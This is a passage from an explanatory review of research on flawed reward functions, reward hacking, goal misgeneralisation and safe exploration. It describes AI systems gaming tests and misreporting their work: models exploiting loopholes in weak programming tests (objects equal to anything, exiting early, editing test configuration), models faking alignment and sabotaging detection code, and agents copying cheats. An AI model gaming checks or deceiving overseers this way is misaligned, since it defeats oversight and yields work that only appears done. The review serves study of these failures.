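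Unhackability concerns whether a proxy could ever mislead, not how bad the result would be. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how much is lost when a proxy includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. In its model, people want more of each attribute, but limited resources force a system to trade some against others.

They illustrate this with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement quality with some effort, so they put those two in the proxy. The table shows one possible path, with starting values chosen for illustration.

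| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Balance | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system improves outcomes, because it moves resources from plentiful attributes to scarce ones. Past the balance point, each gain in revenue does more harm than good, but the proxy score keeps rising. Someone who checked the system halfway through would have concluded that the proxy worked well.

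The loss in this example has a limit, but the theorem gives two conditions under which a system that pursues a fixed proxy to the end will push true utility below any given level. First, very large changes in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which can happen when each attribute brings diminishing benefits. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result then holds for every learning method and every choice of omitted attributes.

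These assumptions are strong. The least realistic may be that the system pursues the proxy to the end, because actual training stops at some point. Many omitted attributes also have a lowest possible level, which limits the damage, although in medicine that level may be a patient's death.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is to have the system hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But nobody can list every attribute, which is the difficulty Amodei and colleagues had with side effects. The second is for people to keep revising the proxy so that it always covers the attributes that matter most at the moment. This guarantees improvement for a while, but only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the system might be wasteful, the only safe choice in the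 worst case is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome in the model. In a hospital, however, people have to observe the system's effects before they can revise its reward, and some of those effects can't be undone.

### Small average errors in a reward model

A reward model can mislead even if it leaves nothing out. Developers usually test one on judgements they kept back from training, but a low average error on those judgements does not guarantee that the model will stay accurate once a policy is trained on it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that this training causes a distributional shift. The policy starts to take actions that were rare in the test data, and the reward model may be inaccurate for those actions.

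A reward model can have a small average error and still produce a harmful policy. For example, a reward model for drug doses might be tested on 1,000 recorded decisions. In 999 of them, the dose is ordinary, the true reward is 1, and the model scores it correctly. In the remaining one, the dose is very high and the true reward is -10, but the model scores it as +2. The average error is only 12 ÷ 1,000 = 0.012, yet a policy trained on this model will give the very high dose every time, because 2 is more than 1. If the high dose were ten times rarer in the records, the average error would be ten times smaller, but the policy would be just as harmful.

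If the average error is $\varepsilon$, the error can be as large as $\varepsilon/p$ on an action that makes up a share $p$ of the data. A guarantee therefore needs a limit on the largest error instead of the average. If the model is never wrong by more than $\delta$ on any step, the policy it rates highest can lose at most $2\delta$ per step compared with the best one, because the model may overrate the chosen policy by $\delta$ and underrate the best one by $\delta$. But medical records contain few examples of treatments that doctors avoid, so a large error would be hardest to detect on those treatments.

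Because their theorem implies that a learned reward is almost certainly hackable, Skalse and colleagues recommend using it to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting and then validating that policy before deployment.

### Goodhart's law and stopping early

The recommender's true utility rose before it fell, as Goodhart's law predicts. Karwowski and colleagues explain this pattern with geometry. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. All the possible policies together form a shape with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's expected return depends on how far it lies in that direction. The angle between the proxy and the true reward measures how much they differ.

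Training on the proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true objective is less than 90 degrees, the true return also rises at first. Eventually the policy reaches a side of the shape and can't go further in that direction, so it slides along the side in whatever direction still increases the proxy. This new direction may lead away from the true objective.

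A clinic's booking system might earn 1 point for each appointment and 1 point for each test it orders. Each appointment does 1 unit of good, but each test does half a unit of harm. The clinic has room for 10 appointments and 30 tests a day. Both earn the same, so the system first increases them together. At 10 of each, the proxy score is 20 and the true benefit is 10 - 5 = 5. The appointments are now full, so the system can only add tests. At 30 tests, the proxy score rises to 40 and the true benefit falls to 10 - 15 = -5.

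Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. The designer needs an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and should stop when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance the policy moves}} < \sin(\theta) \times \text{size of the proxy reward}$$

In the clinic, the proxy gains about 1.41 per unit of distance while appointments and tests are both rising, and 1 once only tests are rising. The true angle is about 72 degrees, which gives a threshold of about 1.34, so the system stops when the appointments are full. If the designers had wrongly believed that the angle was at most 40 degrees, the threshold would have been about 0.91, and the system would have kept ordering tests.

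When the limit on the angle is correct, the rule is certain to prevent the decline, and it did so in all the experiments. But because it guards against every true reward within that angle, it often stopped while the true return was still rising, and lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of task. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was closer to the truth. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential, which fits high-stakes use. The method also requires an estimate of the angle, which could come from asking experts to judge the true reward. In a large task, it takes a lot of computation to work out how often a policy takes each action in each state.

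The same experiments give one of the few figures for how often the problem occurs. Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial tasks, including grids, trees and random networks of states, and randomly drew pairs of rewards, one as the true reward and one as the proxy. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases.

That figure does not estimate the risk in a hospital, because designers don't choose rewards at random, and their mistakes could be milder or more damaging than random ones. A theorem can show that a bad case exists or must follow from certain assumptions. How often that case arises depends on the rewards people write and the tasks they use them for, so measuring it requires observation.

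### Whether one number can express every goal

These results all assume that the true objective is itself a reward function. Reinforcement learning rests on a broader claim, the reward hypothesis, that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined whether the standard kind of reward, which depends only on the current step, not on earlier ones, can express every task. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of individual runs. For each one, they proved that there are tasks no such reward can express.

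One of their examples can be adapted to medicine. A patient gets a weak or a strong drug in the morning and again in the evening, and the doctor would accept any plan except the strong drug both times. The three acceptable plans should tie for first place, but for that to happen, the strong drug must earn the same reward as the weak one at each time of day. Giving the strong drug both times then ties for first place too. A small penalty on the strong drug would put the forbidden plan last, but it would also make the system favour giving the weak drug twice, although the doctor has no such preference.

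Even in tiny tasks, reward functions can't produce every ranking of policies. Skalse and colleagues examined a task with two states and two actions, which allows four policies without randomness. These policies can be ranked from best to worst in 24 ways, but reward functions can produce only 12 of those rankings.

Skalse and colleagues, however, credit earlier work with showing that, for any behaviour a designer wants, some reward makes it the best policy. The limits therefore matter only to a designer who also cares how the other policies rank. Designers in high-stakes fields may well care, because training often stops short of the best policy, and it then matters whether the second-best one is slow or dangerous.

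The impossibility also depends on what the state includes. If the evening state includes which drug the patient had in the morning, one penalty for a second strong dose expresses the doctor's rule exactly. Abel and colleagues left out rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because the number of histories grows so fast that learning becomes difficult. They also found that ordinary rewards can express many tasks, and they gave efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or prove that none exists. Later work has looked for the exact limits of what rewards can express. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which a reward can express tasks that involve several objectives, caution about risk, or what a system can do rather than what it does.

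Even when one number can express a goal, it may be wise not to fix that number during training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares two ways to account for the costs of different errors. The first builds the costs into the model's training. The second trains the model only to predict accurately and applies the costs afterwards. Gans proves that the second is at least as good for any decision based on expected costs and benefits, provided that building in the costs makes extra information less valuable during training. Some common ways of weighting errors may not meet this condition, so designers have to check it.

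In the discharge example, the hospital would first estimate each patient's risk of readmission and then choose $L$. It could change $L$ later without retraining, and a patient's family could see which part of the decision was a prediction and which was a judgement about how bad each kind of error would be. The main proof covers predictions with two possible outcomes, not policies that act over many steps, though Gans makes a similar argument about language models trained on human preferences. Separating the two parts can also lead to worse decisions if the people who have to weigh the errors find the predictions too demanding to use well.

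## Experiments that train systems on flawed rewards

Researchers can study the effects of a flawed reward by experiment when a task is too complicated for a proof. They train a system on a reward they know to be flawed, then score its behaviour with a second reward that the system never receives and that stands in for the true objective.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known early case, which was accidental. An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect that aim, and had included the game in an internal set of tests for learning systems.

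The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored 20% higher on average than human players. According to DeepMind (2020), the points for targets were reward shaping that was not potential-based, so they changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles.

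Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling, but their post includes no test of this. It describes one game and one reward, so it doesn't show which kinds of flaw are dangerous or whether a better learner would have done more or less harm.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied those questions in four simulated settings. In the traffic setting, the policy controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the epidemic setting, it decides each day whether to tighten, loosen or keep a city's social-distancing rules, using data from Austin, Texas. In the insulin setting, it chooses a dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The last setting is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a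 plane flies over a river and shoots enemies.

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies for these settings and sorted them into three types. A proxy has the wrong weight if it covers the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. It has the wrong concept if it measures something other than what matters, such as average speed instead of journey time. It has the wrong scope if it measures the right thing in too few places. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion into local streets.

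| Setting | Type of flaw | Proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weight | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Weight | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Concept | Average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
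| Epidemic | Weight | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | – |
| Epidemic | Concept | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Atari | Weight | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Atari | Concept | Penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Insulin | Concept | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

For each of nine proxy rewards, Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of many sizes. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest, depending on the setting. Larger networks usually scored higher on the proxy, but for five of the nine proxies they scored lower on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, when the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions.

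Training time and the precision of actions mattered as well as network size. In the Atari game, larger networks did no worse when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, but longer training on the same proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In traffic, letting the cars choose their acceleration more finely left the proxy reward roughly unchanged but reduced the true reward. A "no" in the table therefore doesn't mean the proxy is safe.

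Only one of the four proxies with a wrong weight did harm, compared with three of the four with a wrong concept. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule. The total of five harmful proxies out of nine also doesn't estimate how often rewards fail in practice, because Pan and colleagues planted the flaws themselves. They could measure the damage only because they had written down the true reward, which a hospital or a city can't do. Their design is much better at establishing cause. In the epidemic simulator, for instance, the true reward fell as networks grew when the proxy left out political cost, but not when it gave health too little weight.

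### How a merging car brings traffic to a better average

In the clearest of the nine cases, cars from a ramp must merge onto a highway. The true objective is a short average journey time, and the proxy is a high average speed. These seem almost interchangeable, since faster cars arrive sooner.

When a car merges, the cars behind it on the highway have to slow down a little. Policies with smaller networks let the car merge, but policies with larger networks stopped it on the ramp. The highway cars, which greatly outnumber the cars on the ramp, no longer had to slow down, so the average speed went up. But the stopped car never got anywhere, and the average journey became much longer.

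A made-up example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with 6 km to go. If the ramp car stays on the ramp, its journey counts as 20 minutes, the length of the simulation.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the nine highway cars | 72 km/h | 90 km/h |
| Speed of the ramp car | 72 km/h | 0 km/h |
| Average speed (proxy) | 72 km/h | 81 km/h |
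| Average journey (true objective) | 5.0 minutes | 5.6 minutes |

One stopped car in ten can lower the average speed by at most a tenth, however long it waits, but its journey time can grow without limit. At the model size where the behaviour changed, the proxy score rose sharply while the true reward fell, so a chart of the proxy alone would have shown the failure as a large improvement.

The true reward is also an average, so it has the same weakness as the expected return in the discharge example. With 99 highway cars instead of nine, stopping the ramp car would cut the average journey to about 4.2 minutes, and the true reward would also favour leaving one person stuck.

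### Who decides what the true reward is

In two of the other harmful cases, it is less obvious that anything went wrong. The larger networks in the epidemic simulator imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller ones, before intensive-care wards began to fill, and kept both the average level of restrictions and the number of intensive-care patients low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward includes the political cost of imposing rules while the public sees little sign of disease, but a public-health official might well prefer the larger networks' policy.

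The insulin proxy is a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The true reward is the expected cost of treatment for a patient who can't afford the safest option. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. Larger networks reduced the medical risk further but used so much more insulin that treatment became more expensive overall. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* later used the same simulator with health as the true reward and cost as the flawed proxy. These cases are good evidence that a policy follows whichever reward it gets, but weaker evidence of harm, because whether an outcome counts as harmful depends on whose interests the researchers chose as the true objective.

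A proxy reward can correlate positively with the true reward and still lead to reward hacking, so checking the correlation may not catch a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation in four cases, using 30 runs of each policy. It was negative only in the merging-car case, but reward hacking also occurred in some of the cases where it was positive. The correlation was also lower after training than near the beginning, so a check before training would have given too favourable a picture. Amodei and colleagues illustrated the same problem with the robot and its bleach.

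### Detecting a policy that has gone wrong

If nobody can observe the true reward, any warning has to come from the policy's behaviour. Pan and colleagues proposed comparing each new policy with a trusted one, a smaller network that people have checked and found acceptable though not outstanding. In each situation the new policy meets, their detector calculates how likely each policy is to take each action. It then measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities with one of two standard formulas, and takes either the average or the range of those distances over the run. The detector flags the new policy as suspicious if the result is large.

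The researchers tested this on 74 policies for traffic and the epidemic. One of them had labelled 38 of the policies as problematic, based on their true rewards. The scores below give the chance that a detector rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Average distance (Jensen-Shannon) | Average distance (Hellinger) | Range of distance (Hellinger) |
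|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weight | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, wrong scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, wrong concept | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weight | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, wrong concept | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector did well on some tasks and scored below 60% on at least one. The best detector on the epidemic task was among the worst on the traffic task with the wrong scope, and a designer could not have known this without the true reward. The average-distance detectors performed close to chance on the stopped car, the failure that a human observer would probably notice first.

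A detector that measures only distance from a trusted policy can't tell whether a new policy differs because it is worse or because it is better. In medicine the trusted policy would presumably be current care, so the detector would flag any real improvement. That may be acceptable if doctors then review the policy, but less so if the detector blocks it automatically. Pan and colleagues also warn that if designers add a detector to the training objective, training will push the policy toward evading it.

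### A correct reward and a wrong goal

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right end. The researchers then moved it elsewhere. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters competently, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

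In training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had led to the same behaviour, so both earned the same reward. In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

Learning the wrong goal differs from reward hacking in the reward the agent earns. The boat in the lagoon had a high score, whereas the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had a low one. If a hospital kept calculating the reward after deployment, it could notice a policy that had learned the wrong goal, because the reward would drop, but not a policy that was exploiting a flaw in the reward. The remedies also differ. Rewriting the CoinRun reward would not help, since it was already right, but putting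 the coin in other places in even a small share of the training levels made the failure less common.

In goal misgeneralisation, a consequence of distributional shift, a system keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This is easy to confuse with a fault in the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026), for example, treats the terms for the two faults as synonyms. The distinction matters when something goes wrong in use, because investigators who find no fault in the reward may still have to check which situations the training left out.

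### Language models trained on flawed scores

Researchers have since moved much of this work to language models, whose rewards usually come from a reward model or an automatic test. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added a bonus to the reward model's score whenever an answer contained the word "absolutely". The bonus was moderate, at half a standard deviation of the usual scores. Over 100 training steps, models came to use the word in nearly every answer. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering reached that point sooner.

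Subtler flaws have less regular effects. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a small model against scoring rubrics with planted biases. Hacking began at widely varying times, and in two settings it never began. The researchers suspect that the biases in those settings favoured behaviour too rare for the model to come across during training.

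Programming tasks are convenient for these experiments because researchers can give the model a weak set of tests and keep a thorough one for themselves. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way, rewarding it according to the share of weak tests its program passed. The weak tests had three loopholes: a program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, stop the run before the tests finished, or change the tests' configuration file.

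The model's pass rate on the weak tests climbed to 0.86, while its pass rate on the full tests rose to 0.49 at about step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65% of its programs passed the weak tests but failed the full ones almost completely. Anyone watching only the weak tests would have seen steady improvement. The decline on the full tests began well before outright cheating became common at about step 164. In between, the model wrote more programs that were honest attempts but satisfied little beyond the weak tests.

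In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They chose programming tasks with known loopholes from the company's own training of commercial models. They told a model about the loopholes, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents that described them. When they then trained the model on the tasks, it learned to cheat, as expected.

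It also started to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. For example, it cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Standard safety training based on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but not when it acted autonomously on longer tasks. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable worked better. It still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour did not develop.

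This suggests that how a model interprets cheating affects what it learns from it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a test of whether documents could protect a model as instructions did. Before training a model on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, the researchers trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents did not protect it. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on the same problems with the loopholes closed, which helps separate the effects of cheating from those of training on programming in general.

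In the Anthropic experiment, the damage appeared outside the task with the flawed reward. This is worrying for high-stakes uses because an organisation that checked only the original task could miss it. But the experiment does not show how likely this is in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the model with cheats and picked tasks where they would work. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises a similar objection to an earlier study, in which models trained on increasingly easy-to-game tasks sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward. They did so in fewer than 1% of cases, after a sequence of tasks that might never arise naturally. The review rates the evidence from that study and one other as consistent but weak.

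### Cheating that spreads without training

Some cheating requires no further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six released commercial models, whose parameters stayed fixed. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to give the tests any special treatment, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly.

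Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of all submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence that stated the proxy by telling the teams that a program passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, even though the same instructions prohibited it. When team agents received an empty record without the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

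When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. The next agent could still learn from the rejected programs how to pass the test. Warnings in a team chat were more effective. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

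Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem in the same networks, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

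These experiments are good evidence that a model can pass a safety test alone and fail in a group, since Vaid changed only what the agents could see. They are weaker evidence of how often groups fail in practice, because most of the experiments began with a planted cheat and every problem had a test that no program could pass without cheating.

### Whether the sudden changes have recurred

The most alarming part of Pan and colleagues' 2022 work was the phase transitions, which suggested that a designer could test a series of models, find nothing wrong and then get a harmful one at the next size up. Evidence from language models supports this only partly, mostly because later experiments have tended to follow one model through training, whereas Pan and colleagues compared finished policies of different sizes.

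When the reward comes from a reward model, the decline can be smooth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then trained policies on the smaller models and scored them with the large one. The true score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

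Here $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from where it started, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The score rises smoothly, peaks when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and then falls smoothly. Designers who knew the constants could stop at the peak, but they would need true scores to estimate those constants.

Cheating can take over much faster with automatic tests. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks with one of two planted loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts cheated. How often a model cheated before training did not determine when the onset came, and a model that cheated more at first could reach it later. The order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem also affected the timing. Starting with easy problems,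 a common practice, led to an earlier onset than many other orders. One possible reason is that honest solutions become rare once only hard problems remain, so there are fewer of them to compete with cheats.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) supports that explanation with a direct test. Its models first cheated, then solved problems honestly for a while, and then often returned to cheating. The researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, and the cheating came back sooner when the limit was lower. In a high-stakes task where good outcomes are rare, honest behaviour might also earn too little reward to compete with cheating, although nobody has shown this outside programming.

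These changes are fast but can sometimes be predicted. Deng and colleagues built a simple simulation of training, fitted it to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict the onset for eight training plans with a larger model. The typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each plan. Using the simulation to help choose the order of problems delayed the onset by 96.6% on average. Beigi and colleagues found another warning sign by regularly showing the model a fixed set of cheating programs and asking whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. About 40 steps before it began to cheat persistently, the model became good at answering all three questions.

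Both methods require prior knowledge of how a system cheats, which high-stakes designers usually lack. The simulation learns from earlier runs in which someone has labelled every cheat. It predicts when half of all attempts will be cheats, which would be far too late for a system that treats patients. The questions work because the researchers already knew the loopholes and could prepare examples of them.

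The evidence on model size is mixed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that larger models and those specialised for programming are more vulnerable. In one programming model, the rate of cheating rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards. *SpecBench* (2026) finds that stronger models have a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though even the best have some gap. These results don't quite contradict each other, because SpecBench compares models by general ability and doesn't train them on the flawed tests, and a weak model can have a large gap simply because it writes fragile code. Still, the 2022 trend of more capable systems doing worse on the true objective does not hold everywhere, and sudden failure at a particular model size is much better established in the traffic and epidemic simulators than in language models.

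### Attempts at repair

If designers can't write a correct reward, they may be able to correct a bad one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes doing this with comparisons. The designer trains a policy on the proxy and collects some of its runs, along with runs of an acceptable reference policy. A person says which run in each pair is better. The method then learns a correction $g$ and adds it to the proxy:

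$$\hat{r} = r_{\text{proxy}} + g$$

If the proxy and the person rank a pair of runs differently, the designer can raise the reward for the better run or lower it for the worse one. The method favours lowering it, on the grounds that most reward hacking comes from proxies that reward some behaviour too highly. It leaves the reward mostly alone where the two rankings already match. The designer then trains a new policy on the corrected reward and repeats the process.

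*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports tests on the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators used by Pan and colleagues, plus a small game about watering tomatoes. In all four, the repaired reward produced policies that outperformed the reference policy. After two rounds of correction, these policies also beat those from every rival method, except in traffic, where learning a reward from scratch worked equally well. Correcting the flawed proxy was therefore usually more efficient than discarding it, even though the proxy alone led to bad behaviour.

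However, a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons, with some random errors, and no people took part. A full run of the insulin task has 5,760 five-minute steps, so a human judge would have to compare two 20-day records. A person also cannot easily judge what the records leave out. Training for longer on the repaired insulin reward eventually made the policy worse again, which suggests that some of the flaw remained.

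Singha's method tries to avoid the need to find the flaw, by trusting a reward less where it is uncertain. The system keeps five separate estimates of how good each action is and gets ratings from three simulated people. It then picks actions by the score

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the five estimates, $\sigma_m$ is how much they disagree, $\sigma_h$ is how much the raters disagree, and the other symbols are fixed weights. With Singha's settings, an action that looks worth 4 scores only 2 if the two disagreements add up to 1.

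The main test is a grid where reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and entering any of three traps gives 4, although entering a trap is bad under the true reward. Over the last 100 runs, an ordinary learning system entered traps about 4,290 times and Singha's system 274 times, or 93.6% less often. But the average reward for Singha's system was only 1.23, whereas going straight to the goal would have given about 8. It seems to have learned to avoid the traps without reliably doing the task. On a smaller grid, its true return was -4.0, compared with -19.8 for the ordinary system. Singha gives the remaining gap between observed and true return as 3.2, but the reported values, 9.1 observed and -4.0 true, differ by 13.1.

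The simulated raters are a more serious problem. One of them gives ratings that are five times as noisy at the traps as anywhere else, so the raters disagree most there, which in effect marks the traps for the system to avoid. Real people can agree confidently on a bad measure, as OpenAI's researchers did when they assumed that the CoastRunners score would reflect the race. The method would then have little basis for discounting that measure.

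Even a perfect correction to a reward may come too late to undo what a system has learned. Beigi and colleagues took a model that was cheating on 40% of its programs and based its reward on the full tests instead. The rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model could still explain how the old cheats worked about as well as before. After 80 steps, they brought back the flawed tests, and the model began cheating persistently within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

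## Experiments on exploring without causing harm

Training hurt nobody in the experiments so far because the burning boats and stranded cars were simulated. A system that learns by acting on real people can harm them before it has finished learning, even if its reward is exactly right.

A learner has to explore because it gets feedback only on the actions it takes. Suppose a dosing system tries drug B once, the patient does badly for unrelated reasons, and the system picks drug A from then on. If B is the better drug, the system will never learn that.

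The simplest remedy is to act at random now and then. A system that explores on 1% of 10,000 decisions does so 100 times. If it chooses at random among ten actions and one of them is dangerous, as an overdose could be in a hospital, it will take the dangerous action about ten times. The chance that it never does is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Exploring on only 0.1% of decisions would cut the dangerous actions to about one, but the system would also try each of the other actions only about once, which is too little to learn from.

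Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that a learner that explores by following a plan over many steps may do more harm than one that acts at random, because it can carry out a bad plan consistently.

### Six routes from 2016

Amodei and colleagues noted that someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a book about them instead of buying a tiger. They named six ways to make a learning system similarly cautious.

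| Route | Idea | Tests since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-sensitive criteria | Guard against rare disasters as well as poor averages | Some, but the main benchmarks limit only average cost |
| Demonstrations | Start from expert behaviour and stay near it | Mostly as learning from stored records |
| Simulation | Make the mistakes in software | Very widely |
| Bounded exploration | Roam freely only where people can undo or limit the harm | In simulators, and in low-risk health trials |
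| Trusted fallback | Take a risk only if a trusted policy could recover from it | In simulators |
| Human checks | Let a person veto risky actions | In a few studies, including a small health trial |

Simulation is the easiest way to explore without causing harm, but Amodei and colleagues thought some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures everything.

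### A limit on expected cost

The most common formal method separates the task from the danger. Designers keep a reward function for the task and write a second function that gives each step a cost, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. They also choose a limit $d$. The system then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward and $J_c$ the expected total cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), proposed this as the standard approach to safe exploration. They argue against putting a fixed penalty for danger into the reward, because nobody can tell beforehand which penalty will produce the required level of safety. If it is too small, the system behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the system may learn nothing.

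Many algorithms turn the limit into a penalty that adjusts itself. The policy maximises $J_r - \lambda J_c$, and after each round of training the multiplier $\lambda$ changes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\bigr)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises while the expected cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

In the discharge example, suppose the hospital limits readmissions to 10% of patients instead of assigning each one a fixed penalty. A bed-day still subtracts 1 from the reward, and the risk of readmission is still 0.20 today and 0.05 after one more day. Let $\eta$ be 10 and let $\lambda$ start at 0. With no penalty for readmission, the system sends everyone home, 20% return, and $\lambda$ rises by 10 × (0.20 - 0.10) = 1. After seven such rounds, $\lambda$ passes 6.7, the threshold at which an extra day becomes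 worthwhile. It then moves between 6.5 and 7.5, and the system keeps patients for the extra day in two rounds out of three, so readmissions average exactly 10%.

The hospital never had to choose a penalty for readmissions, because the algorithm set it through the multiplier $\lambda$. But in the first seven rounds, the readmission rate was twice the permitted level, since $\lambda$ starts to rise only after readmissions exceed the limit. Patients with identical risks also got different treatment depending on the round in which they arrived.

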